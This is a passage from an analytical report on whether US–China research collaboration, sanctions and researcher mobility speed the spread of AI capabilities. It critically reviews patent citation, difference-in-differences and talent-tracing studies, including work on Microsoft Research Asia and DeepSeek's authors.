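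Han and colleagues and Fang and colleagues both found that Chinese and American technologies grew more integrated for most of the period. Fang and colleagues describe the earlier study as finding that integration itself rose and then fell, which makes the contrast with AI look sharper than it is. The two studies differ more on dependence. In a summary for VoxChina, Han and colleagues report that China depends less on the United States in emerging fields such as machine learning than in mature ones such as pharmaceuticals. Fang and colleagues found that Chinese AI patents depend more on American ones than other Chinese patents do. Some of the disagreement may come from definitions, since Fang and colleagues use a much broader AI category and compare it with all other technologies combined. Their data also run four years longer.

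Han and colleagues also found a cycle. When China became less dependent in a field, the two countries tended to decouple (cite each other less) in that field a year later. When they decoupled, China tended to become more dependent two years later. The researchers suggest that Chinese companies loosen their ties after mastering one generation of technology, then need foreign technology again when the next arrives. After decoupling, Chinese companies also produced more patents but became less productive, so a rise in patents does not necessarily mean a rise in capability.

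*The link between China's catchup process and the China-US technology decoupling* (2025) found, using data from 2008 to 2021, that as China catches up in a field, decoupling first falls and then rises. Both changes are larger where the two countries co-own more patents. Co-owning a patent is closer to collaboration than citing one. But the study shows only a correlation, and fields with many co-owned patents may also have more trade, investment and movement of staff.

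### Distance, size and specialisation

One country's patents may cite another's AI patents for reasons unrelated to joint research. To measure some of these reasons, *Owning the Intelligence* uses a gravity model to predict how often such citations occur. Economists developed this kind of model to predict trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them.

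Doubling the distance between two countries goes with only about 5% fewer citations once the model includes each country's number of AI patents and the similarity of their specialisms. In the simplest version of the model, it goes with about a third fewer. The number of patents matters much more than distance, since 10% more AI patents in either country goes with about 7% more citations. Sharing an official language goes with about 56% more citations in the fuller version. EU membership makes no clear difference.

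The study measures specialisation by comparing how countries' AI patents are spread across technical classes, on a scale from 0 for portfolios with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. Countries with more similar portfolios cite each other slightly more, and a 10% increase in similarity is associated with about 0.6% more citations. The United States and China score 0.78, compared with an average of 0.34 for all pairs of countries.

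The two countries would therefore cite each other often even if their researchers never met, because both have many AI patents and work on similar things. Distance has only a weak effect on patent citations. It should matter more if citations mostly traced tacit knowledge, like that of the TEA laser's builders, although people also collaborate across oceans. The model doesn't include joint research, so it can't show whether countries that collaborate more also cite each other more than expected from their size and specialisms.

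### From joint papers to patents inside China

*The network advantage* (2026), by Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues, comes closer to testing collaboration itself. It uses 176,441 AI papers to map co-authorship among 26 Chinese regions from 2006 to 2020, then tests whether a region filed more AI patents when the regions it co-authored with were filing more. Anyone can read a published paper, so an advantage for the co-authors' regions suggests that collaborators learned things from each other that weren't in the paper.

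They found a small advantage. If AI patents per person rose by 10% in all of a region's partner regions, the region's own would rise by about 0.5%. The estimate only just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance.

Strong regions may simply choose each other as partners, which would produce the same pattern without any transfer. To guard against this, the team predicted how much each pair of regions would collaborate, partly from how many elite universities founded before 1966 each region has per person. They then controlled for the collaboration that the prediction did not explain. This works only if these old universities affect AI patenting solely through research collaboration. Barabuffi and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that such universities are good at research but poor at turning it into products. But in the rankings by Fang and colleagues, five of the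 ten largest holders of Chinese AI patents are universities, including Tsinghua, which dates from 1911. Old universities may therefore raise a region's patent count directly, which could account for some of the apparent benefit of joint papers.

The benefit also goes almost entirely to regions where private Chinese companies do most of the high-tech research and development. Regions dominated by state-owned or foreign companies gain almost nothing from the same links. Barabuffi and colleagues suggest that private companies face more competition and keep more of the profit from a new product, so they have more reason to look for and use distant research. The size of this difference is uncertain. Taken at face value, the estimates imply that joint papers help only where private companies do more than about half of the high-tech research, and the typical region in the sample is well below that.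 This is hard to reconcile with the positive average effect the team found across regions.

If know-how passes from universities to private companies, it may not pass mainly through patents. Fang and colleagues calculated how often Chinese private companies cite AI patents from three kinds of owner, adjusting for how many patents each kind holds. An even split would give each kind a score of 0.33. Patents from other private companies score 0.47, those from state-owned companies 0.32, and those from research institutions, including universities, 0.21. Companies may instead learn from academics through papers, joint projects or hiring.

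All of these links are within China, where partners share a language and a government and have no visa rules or export controls between them. Collaboration across a border could have a smaller effect because of those barriers, or a larger one because the partners have more to teach each other. The researchers also couldn't separate writing papers together from inventing together, because they lacked data on co-inventors. The study's most useful lesson for the international question is that transferring know-how does little unless the recipient can use it and has a reason to.

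### What patents miss

Patent citations, like citations of papers, record the use of published knowledge, and people can read a patent without a collaborator. A patent may even be heavily cited because it explained enough for a stranger to use. In their summary, Fang and colleagues warn that limits on collaboration could slow diffusion and innovation, and that China is more exposed to such limits. They may be right, but their data can't establish this because they measured citation, not collaboration.

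A better test would follow inventors instead of countries. Researchers could match Chinese inventors who had shared a patent with an American to similar inventors who hadn't, and compare how soon each group began to use new American techniques. They would have to analyze US-trained inventors separately, since these inventors may have brought know-how home without any joint project. In related work, *Technological Decoupling?* (2024) found that US sanctions reduced targeted Chinese companies' patenting mainly by reducing their collaboration with American inventors.

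Even a perfect test based on patents would reveal little about the newest AI systems. Patenting a method requires publishing it, and a company that trains models on its own machines can usually keep its methods secret instead. A patent on a training technique is also less valuable because its owner would find it hard to prove that a rival had copied the technique.

The rankings fit this. In the list by Fang and colleagues, IBM holds the most US AI patents and Canon, the camera and printer maker, is third. Google and Microsoft also rank high, so some frontier companies do patent AI inventions. But OpenAI and Anthropic appear in none of the top tens, nor among the 20 largest applicants worldwide in *Owning the Intelligence*. Both companies are young and the data end in 2023, so their absence doesn't prove secrecy. US patents in natural language processing peaked at 7,930 in 2020 and then fell,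 while large language models were improving quickly. US patenting as a whole also declined in those years, which may explain part of the fall, but anyone judging progress in language models by these patents would have thought it was slowing.

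## Testing what happens when research ties are cut

Counts of joint papers and patent citations can't show what the partners would have achieved without each other, partly because researchers choose whom to work with. Sudden breaks in ties are better evidence because researchers don't choose them. When a government makes joint work harder for political reasons, it affects improving and declining laboratories alike, so economists can check whether researchers who lost partners fell behind similar researchers who kept theirs. Worsening relations between the United States and China have produced several such breaks since 2016.

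### How difference-in-differences works

Comparing researchers before and after a break isn't enough, because other things change in the same years. Chinese science was growing quickly, so a researcher who lost an American partner might still have published more than before. Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing the change in a group hit by an event (the treated group) with the change in a similar group that was not (the control group):

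effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

With invented numbers for citations per researcher per year:

| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese researchers with US co-authors | 60 | 66 | +6 |
| Chinese researchers with European co-authors | 58 | 68 | +10 |
| Estimated effect of the break | | | −4 |

If the first group had gained 10 citations like the control group, it would have reached 70. It reached only 66, so the break reduced its citations by 4. A before-and-after comparison of the first group alone would miss this loss, because its citations still rose. The two groups can start at different levels because the formula uses only the changes.

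The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event, which is called parallel trends. Suppose researchers with American partners would have gained only 7 citations without the event, perhaps because more of them worked in a slow-growing field. The true effect is then −1, and the other −3 of the estimate comes from the difference in trends.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the event, so researchers check whether the groups followed parallel trends in the years before it. They usually report a p-value, the probability of seeing a divergence at least that large if the trends were parallel. A value below 0.05 suggests that the groups were already diverging. A high value is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the trends would have stayed parallel in later years, when a pandemic, for example, might hit one group harder.

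### Losing American co-authors

In November 2018 the US attorney general, Jeff Sessions, launched the China Initiative to counter Chinese economic espionage. Few of its cases included espionage charges, and many involved researchers who had held US federal grants without disclosing all their Chinese posts and income. The Justice Department announced the end of the programme in early 2022. *The China Initiative must end* (Thorp, 2022), published that February, said investigators had found very little evidence, if any, of trade secrets reaching China prematurely. Thorp edits the *Science* journals and was arguing for closure, but if the assessment is right, the programme mainly affected ordinary joint research.

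Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, measured that effect on researchers in China. They used publications from 2008 to 2012 to identify 23,662 researchers who relied heavily on American co-authors and had no European ones, and 17,858 who relied heavily on European co-authors and had no American ones. They followed both groups from 2013 to 2021 and adjusted for field, seniority and earlier success. They took 2015 as the last normal year because some researchers may have expected trouble once Donald Trump won the 2016 election. Their estimates cover all the US restrictions on joint research that began in 2018, not just the China Initiative.

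Their main estimates, per researcher per year, are:

| Outcome | Average before | Change | Percentage change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All papers | 3.06 | −0.074 | −2% |
| Papers in the top 5% of journals | 0.179 | −0.016 | −9% |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | 0.043 | −0.006 | −14% |
| Citations | 63.6 | −3.9 | −6% |

Researchers who had relied on Americans wrote nearly as many papers as before, compared with the control group, but fewer important ones.

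A loss of quality is likely, but its size is uncertain. The citation result fails the check for parallel trends, with a p-value of 0.006, so some of the 6% may reflect a divergence that began before the restrictions. The results for top journals and for the most cited papers pass the check. However, the top-journal result has a margin of error from about 2% to 16%, and it depends on how the researchers rank journals. When they used the ranking supplied by their database, the fall shrank to about 2% and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

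The most successful researchers, those in the top third by earlier citations, lost about 13% of their citations, compared with about 6% for researchers in each of the other thirds. Losses were also larger in fields that Americans dominate, where equally good partners outside the US are harder to find.

The American partner's role also mattered. Researchers who had mostly worked under American last authors, usually the heads of laboratories, published 23% fewer top-journal papers, while those whose American co-authors were usually middle authors in supporting roles showed no clear change. This is consistent with senior partners passing on the most valuable know-how. However, the 23% figure also fails the check for parallel trends, and the comparison excludes computer science because papers in that field often list authors alphabetically.

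### Why the losses exceeded the Americans' share of the work

Researchers in the treated group were as likely as the control group to publish with somebody new, but their new partners were less often American and had weaker records. The average h-index of the treated researchers' co-authors fell by about 3%. A researcher has an h-index of 15 if 15 of their papers have at least 15 citations each. Lu and Xiao's *The impact of Economic Sanctions towards China-US Scientific Collaboration* describes a similar shift at seven Chinese universities that the United States put on its restricted-entity list in 2019 and 2020. Their joint papers with Americans fell after 2019, while their work with other Chinese institutions and other countries kept growing. Lu and Xiao haven't yet estimated how much of this the listing caused.

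Aghion and colleagues also compared the total loss with the Americans' share of the lost work. If half of a joint paper's authors are American, the Americans account for half a paper. By this measure, the treated researchers lost American contributions worth 0.004 top-journal papers a year, but their total output of such papers fell by 0.016, four times as much. This is roughly the loss we would expect if a typical joint project collapsed entirely when the Americans left.

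But American partners may have been essential because they supplied money, equipment, fluent English or a good reputation with journal editors, rather than know-how. The data do rule out the possibility that the papers were just as good but had lost their American readers, because citations from authors in China also fell, even though those authors tend to favour Chinese work.

### A smaller estimate, and how matching can mislead

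In 2024, Moxin Li and Yang Wang studied the same break with a similar design. They also concluded that it harmed Chinese researchers who had worked with Americans, but they estimated a considerably smaller effect. Aghion and colleagues attribute the difference to the way Li and Wang matched the two groups on their output just before the break.

Limiting a study to researchers who published every year before ties were cut can create a false effect. Suppose researchers with American partners publish one paper every year, other researchers average one every two years, and cutting ties has no effect. The sample would include everyone in the first group but only the unusually lucky members of the second. After the break, the lucky ones return to an average of half a paper a year, while the first group continues at one. Comparing the changes in the two groups' output would wrongly show that losing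 partners raised output by half a paper a year.

Matching on recent output can therefore hide a loss, but the example doesn't show how much it hid in Li and Wang's data. Aghion and colleagues' larger estimate could also be too high for Chinese science as a whole, because they left out anyone who had worked with both Americans and Europeans. Li and Wang kept these researchers in the treated group. They publish more than the rest on average, and they probably found it easier to replace American collaborators because they already knew Europeans.

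### Losing a co-author and reading less

In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) date the break to 2016, when hostile rhetoric rose during the US presidential campaign, and their data end in 2019. They found that researchers in China cited less American work after the break but published about as much as before, which seems at first to contradict the results above.

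The first finding comes from 2.1 million papers by teams in China, comparing the share of their references that went to American papers with the share that went to British ones. The comparison with Britain controls for Chinese researchers' general tendency to cite foreign work less as Chinese science improves. After 2016, the American share fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British one, or about 6.5% of its usual level. For papers that were both recent and among the 1% most cited in their field, it fell by 3.2 points, or about 11%. American teams cited Chinese work as often as before, relative to British teams.

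The second finding comes from comparing 5,983 researchers in China who had mostly cited American rather than British work with 5,994 who had done the opposite. The first group's output of papers fell about 2% relative to the second group's, and its output weighted by journal standing fell about 0.5%. Neither change is statistically distinguishable from zero.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both estimate that the number of papers fell by about 2%. They differ on quality, where they measure different losses. The treated researchers in Aghion and colleagues lost co-authors. Those in Flynn and colleagues were readers of American science, and many of them may never have had an American co-author. Some of that study's control group, who mainly read British science, may also have lost American co-authors, which would make the difference between the groups smaller.

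Flynn and colleagues describe the fall in citations as a decline in access to American research, but anyone with a subscription or an internet connection could still read most of the published papers. A researcher who cites 6.5% fewer American papers may have found substitutes, or may have read the papers and chosen not to cite them. A researcher who loses a co-author, however, loses things that papers don't contain, including tacit knowledge, daily criticism and the use of a laboratory.

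Timing could also explain part of the difference. Flynn and colleagues had only one year of data from after the China Initiative began, whereas the losses in the longer study seemed to grow over time. The team also matched researchers partly on their 2013–2015 output, which could hide a loss for the reason described above. Their estimates don't rule out a fall of up to 4% in quality-weighted output. So the contrast between the studies fits the view that working together passes on more knowledge than reading does, but it isn't a clean test.

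The First World War was a harsher test of what happens when researchers lose contact with foreign science. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), as summarised by Flynn and colleagues, found that the war reduced both international cooperation and the flow of knowledge between countries. Scientists who had depended on the best foreign research became less productive. This supports the general idea that people working near the frontier do worse when they can't follow what others there are doing.

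The wartime disruption is weaker evidence about collaboration, because the war cut off publications and personal contact together. If missing publications caused much of the damage, the modern equivalent would be closing off papers and code, and a country that lost only its joint projects would suffer less. That would also explain why Chinese output had changed so little by 2019, when Chinese researchers were reading somewhat less American work.

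### The cost to scientists in the United States

In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign support for its grant holders. By July 2021 the disclosed cases involved 214 scientists at at least 93 institutions, and 90% concerned money from China or activities there. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studies the effect on life scientists in the United States. It compares 35,140 who had written papers with people in China between 2010 and 2014 to 78,086 whose foreign co-authors were all in other countries.

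After 2018, the first group published 2.1% fewer biomedical papers than it would have if it had followed the same trend as the second, and its papers received 10.1% fewer citations. As in China, quality fell more than quantity. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and was larger in fields where NIH money and joint work with China were more important.

At the start, scientists with Chinese partners published 5.9 papers a year, twice as many as the control group, and received more than three times as many citations. Groups this different might well have diverged anyway. The team therefore gave extra weight to the control scientists who most resembled those with Chinese partners, and the estimates hardly changed.

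Stanford SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* reports a citation loss of 7.1% from an earlier version of the analysis, which had data only to 2020. The higher figure in the later version may mean the damage was growing, but the sample had also changed.

Lost collaboration explains only part of this damage, because scientists who lose a grant publish less even if their partners in China are still available. The team interviewed 12 scientists, some of whom had lost their NIH funding for several years. Others had lost Chinese students, or the use of laboratories and machines their work depended on. Several had become reluctant to start projects with partners in China and had changed topic instead.

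The loss may also be specific to fields that depend on the NIH. Aghion and colleagues treat the biomedical findings as evidence that both countries lost, but in their own study, which covered many sciences, American researchers with Chinese co-authors did not appear to be affected.

Flynn and colleagues found a larger fall in output, but they studied researchers grouped by ethnicity rather than by collaboration. They used names to identify 45,177 ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States and matched them with similar colleagues. After 2016 the ethnically Chinese researchers published about 8% fewer papers overall and 11% fewer in American journals. They were also about 10% more likely to stop publishing altogether in a given year.

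This 8–11% fall was just as large among those who had no Chinese co-authors, grants or previous addresses and had never cited Chinese work, so it doesn't measure the value of collaboration with China. Output also fell among people with Chinese surnames but non-Chinese first names, many of whom probably grew up in the United States. Flynn and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to fear and a sense of hostility. In a survey they cite, 72% of US-based scientists of Chinese descent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers. Restrictions aimed at joint research can therefore also reduce the output of people who aren't involved in it.

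### Companies under US sanctions

Patent data cover companies, which matter more to frontier AI than universities do. *Technological Decoupling?*, the World Bank working paper on US sanctions, identified 182 Chinese firms on the Entity List, the main US list of restricted entities. It compared firms listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same sectors that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% after adjusting for how often other patents cited them. Another method, designed for events that hit firms in different years, puts the unadjusted fall at about 24%, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

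The researchers attribute the fall entirely to firms that had worked with American inventors before. They found a similar split among firms that were not on the list but worked in the same technologies as listed ones. Converted from logarithms to percentages, their estimates for total patent applications are:

| Firms | No earlier partners in the other country | Earlier partners in the other country |
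| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese firms on the list | +56% | −19% |
| Other Chinese firms in the same technologies | +4% | −9% |
| US firms in the same technologies | +23% | −6% |

The 56% rise is hard to take literally because the calculation gives a lot of weight to firms that went from no patents in a year to one or two. Among listed firms that applied for at least one patent in a given year, patenting showed no clear change at those without American partners and fell by about 16% at those with them.

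A firm on the US Entity List loses more than research collaborators, because American suppliers need a licence to sell it certain goods, software and technology. After the phone maker Huawei was listed in 2019, it lost Google's services and access to the newest chips. A firm that invents with Americans probably also buys more from them, so it may lose both a research partner and an important supplier. Grouping firms by their earlier research partners therefore can't separate the effects of these two losses.

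The second row of the table is better evidence, because those firms weren't on the list and could still buy American goods. If their patenting fell only where they had American partners, lost collaboration is a more likely cause. They also went on to work with fewer American inventors. But their patenting may have fallen because they lost sales to listed customers, or because American suppliers became cautious about the whole field. The difference disappears for total patents when the comparison includes only firms that applied for a patent that year, although it remains for patents filed abroad.

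In the third row, American firms with Chinese partners also did worse, even though they faced no limit on buying American technology. American firms as a whole showed no change, which suggests that sanctions moved invention from firms with Chinese partners to firms without them. But a company that worked with Huawei's engineers may also have sold to Huawei, so lost business could be part of the explanation here too.

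All three rows share a weakness because the published equation has no separate term for control-group firms that had foreign partners. If the China Initiative slowed every Chinese firm with American collaborators, listed or not, the calculation would attribute some of that slowdown to the Entity List. The evidence that collaboration matters is therefore suggestive, and weaker than the evidence that listing reduced patenting.

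Listed firms that held the most patents lost almost none of their total applications, while the others lost about 15%. Among individual researchers, by contrast, the most successful lost the most. A large firm can assign its own engineers to a problem that an American partner used to handle, but a professor usually can't. Chinese companies with big research departments may therefore be less vulnerable to broken ties than the results for academics imply.

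### From affected researchers to the whole country

A loss that is large for the affected researchers can still be small relative to their country's total output. Aghion and colleagues measured a loss of about 355 top-journal papers a year in their treated group, or around 1% of China's output of such papers in 2017. The group also lost about 92,000 citations a year, equal to three to four months of growth in citations of Chinese papers, which had been rising by about 310,000 a year. Both losses are probably overestimated, because a paper by several treated researchers is counted more than once.

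Many other Chinese researchers also had American partners, so the national loss must be larger than the group's. To estimate it, the team took the fall in American authors' share of Chinese papers between 2017 and 2021 and multiplied it by the ratio of total to direct losses in the treated group:

top-journal papers: (12% − 7%) × 4 = 20%

all papers: (3.5% − 2.4%) × 3.7 = 4.1%

They conclude that researchers in China would have published about 72,000 top-journal papers in 2021 without the restrictions, instead of 60,000. These figures don't quite match the 20%, because the missing 12,000 papers are 20% of 60,000 but only 17% of 72,000.

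The multiplier of four matters much more than this slip. It was estimated from researchers who depended heavily on Americans, and others probably found replacements more easily. If losing an American coauthor had removed only that person's share of a paper, the multiplier would be one and the national loss would be 5%.

The estimate also assumes that joint work with Americans would have kept pace with China's total output, as work with Europeans did. If 355 papers were around 1% of the total in 2017, that total was roughly 35,000. Provided the team counted both years in the same way, the American contribution was about 4,200 papers in both 2017 (12% of 35,000) and 2021 (7% of 60,000). On these rough figures, the American share fell because the rest of China's output grew. Most of the 12,000 missing papers would then be expected growth that didn't occur, and some of that growth might not have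 occurred even if research ties had not been cut.

The national loss in top-journal papers is therefore probably between 1% and 20%, and the upper end depends on strong assumptions. For all papers, the team's method gives a loss of only about 4%. Chinese output in top journals kept rising throughout, and the team calls the overall effect "relatively modest".

China probably lost more in total than the United States, because more of its researchers were exposed. In 2018, about 146,000 researchers in China had American co-authors, while about 99,000 in the United States had Chinese ones. A government that cares only about its relative position might accept a loss smaller than its rival's. But these totals leave out ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States who had no ties to China but still published less.

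### What carries over to frontier AI

None of these studies measures a frontier AI capability. Most combine many sciences or look only at medicine. Journals are a poor measure of AI research because researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. The World Bank paper comes closest, since the Entity List includes Huawei and several makers of supercomputers, but it counts patents, which frontier companies often avoid. The main estimates use data that end between 2019 and 2021, before the boom in large language models.

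Cutting ties could hurt AI research more than the average science, because Chinese researchers lost the most in fields that Americans dominated, and Americans have led much of AI. Or it could hurt less, because AI researchers can download code and trained models that replace some of what a partner would have explained. The studies also mostly concern university scientists, who may never have had access to the methods that frontier companies keep secret, so cutting their ties could reduce the number of good papers without delaying any frontier system.

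Even with a perfect estimate of lost papers, we couldn't calculate how much collaboration speeds the spread of AI capabilities, because the studies record how much people published and how often others cited their work, not when they first mastered a technique. A laboratory that publishes 9% fewer top papers might learn to train a large model a year later, or might not be delayed at all.

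## Separating joint research from the movement of people

The studies of broken ties treat an American co-author as a partner in joint research. Often that co-author is also a former supervisor, classmate or colleague, from whom the Chinese researcher learned a great deal before they wrote the paper. In that case the know-how crossed the border when the researcher moved home, and the joint paper is later evidence of it. This distinction matters for the counterfactual speed-up because hiring is another way for a recipient to gain a capability.

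### Why people carry more than papers

A joint paper may have its authors working together on one problem for a few months. Someone who takes a doctorate or a job abroad spends years watching how a laboratory chooses problems, abandons failing experiments and fixes broken training runs. The next employer can ask that person about things no joint project would have covered. In Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society says tacit knowledge, such as knowing which research questions are most useful, moves with the researcher.

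Patent citations give a rough idea of how much a scientist's location matters. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) linked people who earned US science and engineering doctorates between 1980 and 2019 to their later papers and counted which countries' patents cited those papers. For papers emigrants published before leaving, about 70% of the citations came from American patent owners and about 2% from owners in the destination country. For papers published after the move, the shares were about 50% and 10%.

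Companies in both countries can read the papers, so the shift suggests having the author nearby helps them use the work. But scientists who move may choose topics that suit local industry, and some of the new citations may come from their own employers. American owners still made five times as many later citations as owners in the destination country, so plenty of published science is useful far from its author.

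### How the data confuse the two routes

Returning scientists often keep writing papers with their old laboratories. AlShebli and colleagues found that AI scientists who had moved from the United States to China wrote with Americans far more often than similar scientists who hadn't moved. So a comparison of Chinese researchers with and without American co-authors is partly a comparison of people who have and haven't lived in the United States.

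An invented example shows how misleading this can be. The table gives the average number of months before a Chinese research group can use a new American technique:

| | No joint papers with Americans | Joint papers with Americans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leader never worked in the US | 20 | 18 |
| Leader once worked in the US | 12 | 11 |

Joint papers save one or two months here, while a leader's time in the United States saves seven or eight. Now suppose that 90% of the groups with joint papers have a leader who worked in the United States, compared with 10% of the other groups. The averages are:

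with joint papers: 0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 18 = 11.7 months

without joint papers: 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 20 = 19.2 months

Anyone who compared only these averages would credit joint papers with saving 7.5 months.

Comparing leaders with the same work history separates the effect of joint research from that of people moving, but it can also remove part of the effect of collaboration. Some people get a job abroad because they met the employer through a joint project, so the move is a result of the collaboration.

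### Microsoft Research Asia

A company laboratory abroad combines joint research with the movement of people, because its staff do research with foreign colleagues every day and can then leave for a local employer. The best-known case is Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft opened beside Tsinghua University in Beijing in 1998 and MIT Technology Review called "the world's hottest computer lab" in 2004. According to MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019), by the China analyst Matt Sheehan, the lab's work went into Windows, Xbox graphics and a better way to type Chinese.

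Sheehan traced the four people who wrote the laboratory's most famous paper, on deep residual networks. All four had earned their degrees in mainland China or Hong Kong, and none seems to have lived or worked anywhere else before. By 2019 all of them had left Microsoft. Kaiming He joined Facebook's AI laboratory in California. Xiangyu Zhang and Jian Sun went to Megvii, a Chinese computer vision company that the United States later put on the Entity List over surveillance in Xinjiang. Shaoqing Ren co-founded Momenta, a self-driving car company in Beijing.

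Megvii could use residual networks without hiring anyone, because the team had put the paper online straight after winning an image-recognition contest in 2015. Competitors quickly adopted the technique because it added only one thing to a common method. By hiring the two researchers, Megvii gained their ability to find the next technique.

By 2023 the laboratory had more than 5,000 alumni, according to MacroPolo's *The Chinese Talent Behind Your Favorite Generative AI Product* (2023). Jingdong Wang worked there for 14 years, then joined the search company Baidu and became its chief scientist. Wei-Ying Ma worked there for 15 years before becoming a vice-president of the AI laboratory at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Other alumni have included Baidu's president and Alibaba's chief technology officer.

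Critics say this helped a rival. *Microsoft Aided an Adversary's AI Ambitions*, a report from the Washington think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that Microsoft trained thousands of Chinese scientists and engineers and passed on knowledge and tools that strengthened China's military and surveillance state. It adds that several leading engineers at DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable models surprised the industry in January 2025, had developed their skills at the laboratory.

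The defence of the laboratory is that Microsoft and the United States also gained talent and results from it. Jianfeng Gao led its language research from 2000 to 2005 and went on to run Microsoft's deep learning group, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 cites Gao's work. Facebook hired Kaiming He. MacroPolo also counts as a benefit the Chinese researchers who made up nearly a fifth of GPT-4's core contributors, but most of them had taken graduate degrees in the United States, so they are better evidence that American universities attract talent than that the Beijing laboratory supplied it.

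Both sides may be right about different periods. Sheehan thinks China's AI industry would have risen significantly later if Microsoft had never opened the laboratory. He is much less sure what would have happened if Washington had forced it to close in 2012. The laboratory's researchers might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, or to Baidu, which opened a deep learning institute in 2013. These are one analyst's judgements, but the reasoning fits the speed-up formula. As Chinese employers became able to train people themselves, capabilities would have arrived sooner by other routes, so the laboratory contributed less.

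### What a list of alumni can prove

A list of a laboratory's alumni is good evidence that its knowledge could reach other companies. If people who spent 15 years in an American company's laboratory went on to run AI research at Baidu and ByteDance, those companies had access to whatever those people had learned.

Lists of successful alumni are poor evidence of how much Microsoft's laboratory contributed, because it hired some of China's best graduates. Suppose 10% of its alumni became senior managers at Chinese technology companies, as did 8% of equally able graduates who started elsewhere. The laboratory would then account for about 2 percentage points, and the other 8 would reflect whom it hired. The lists also leave out most of the other 5,000 alumni, and they often don't distinguish summer interns from people who stayed for a decade. A fairer test would compare applicants whom Microsoft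 narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected.

### The laboratory in 2026

Microsoft Research Asia still operates in Beijing but now also has laboratories or staff in Shanghai, Hong Kong, Tokyo, Singapore and Vancouver. The Singapore branch had been open for a year when Microsoft Research published *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* in September 2026.

This spread comes as Microsoft's wider business in China is shrinking. *Microsoft retreats in China, but AI boom helps it keep a window* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, says the company has closed at least 15 branch offices and joint ventures there in five years and considered leaving in 2023. It stayed partly because it earns good money from Chinese companies that operate abroad and partly, according to two insiders, to keep its access to Chinese engineers.

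Microsoft has reason to value that access. Caijing's *微软亚太研发集团主席换届 张祺博士接任* (2026) reports that the company made Zhang Qi chair of its Asia-Pacific research and development group in September 2026. Zhang had founded a search advertising team that helped bring in more than $10 billion over nine years, and had worked extensively with the Beijing laboratory. A government that closed such a laboratory to protect its own know-how would also stop know-how from the laboratory reaching Microsoft.

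### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

DeepSeek offers a more direct look at the people behind a frontier system. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people named on the company's first five papers. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, published the pair's update, which adds two papers on newer models:

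| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with a known career history | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

Of the 49 in the first study, 31 had a US affiliation for only one year. The 31 people who wrote all seven papers in the update have had more international careers than the rest, since only ten have worked solely at Chinese institutions.

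These figures are less reliable than they look. They come from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers, where work by different people with the same name can be attributed to one person. Many Chinese researchers share names, and the list of supposed US affiliations includes a children's hospital, the drug companies Pfizer and Amgen, and a charity for infants. The first study also shows DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, moving back and forth between China and the United States, which is probably another researcher's career. Such mistakes credit DeepSeek's staff with American experience they never had. They would also help explain why authors with US affiliations have the most citations (4,108 on average in the update), because merging two people's records adds their citations together.

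Other errors have the opposite effect and hide foreign training, so people recorded as having worked "only in China" may still have had foreign help. Someone who took a master's degree in California without publishing anything would have no US affiliation in the data. An engineer who trained at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would probably be counted as having worked only at Chinese institutions, even though an American company trained them.

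The update reports that 70% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China, and takes this as evidence that the United States fails to keep the people it trains. The sample can't support that conclusion because it includes only people who worked at DeepSeek. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers went to the United States, 900 stayed, and 40 of the 100 who returned joined DeepSeek. A study of DeepSeek's staff would find that all 40 had returned to China, and would miss the 900 who stayed in the United States.

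The most important finding for diffusion is that more than half of the authors are in the China-only group. This holds despite these problems, because merged records can only make that group look too small. DeepSeek evidently didn't need most of its staff to have worked abroad, though a few well-placed people could still have brought important know-how with them.

### Could a small share of inventors matter?

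Patents show the same pattern across a much wider group of technologies. *Chinese Sputnik Moments?* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, working paper, July 2026) compiled almost 14 million Chinese patent publications and picked out those in technologies that the US Defense Department considers critical, such as AI, hypersonics and biotechnology. Fewer than one in ten of these involved an inventor with experience or training in the United States. *Chinese Patents in Several Critical Technologies Are Closer to the Scientific Frontier* (Ostertag, 2026) reports that universities filed about 27% of these patents, compared with 3.3% in the United States.

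*Global Mobile Inventors*, by Bahar, Choudhury and colleagues, found that inventors who move between countries are two to three times as productive as those who don't. The one-in-ten figure is a share of patents, so it already includes any extra patents that returnees file. Returnees would matter more than their share of patents indicates only if their patents were better than average or if they improved the work of people around them.

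*Sputnik Moments* (Lerner, Narain and colleagues, 2025), a set of slides from the same project, tested both possibilities for people who had worked at one of 500 large, innovative American companies. It defined breakthrough patents as the top tenth on a score based on the patents' text. These people appeared on 1.40% of breakthrough patents and 1.41% of the others, so their patents were no more likely to be breakthroughs.

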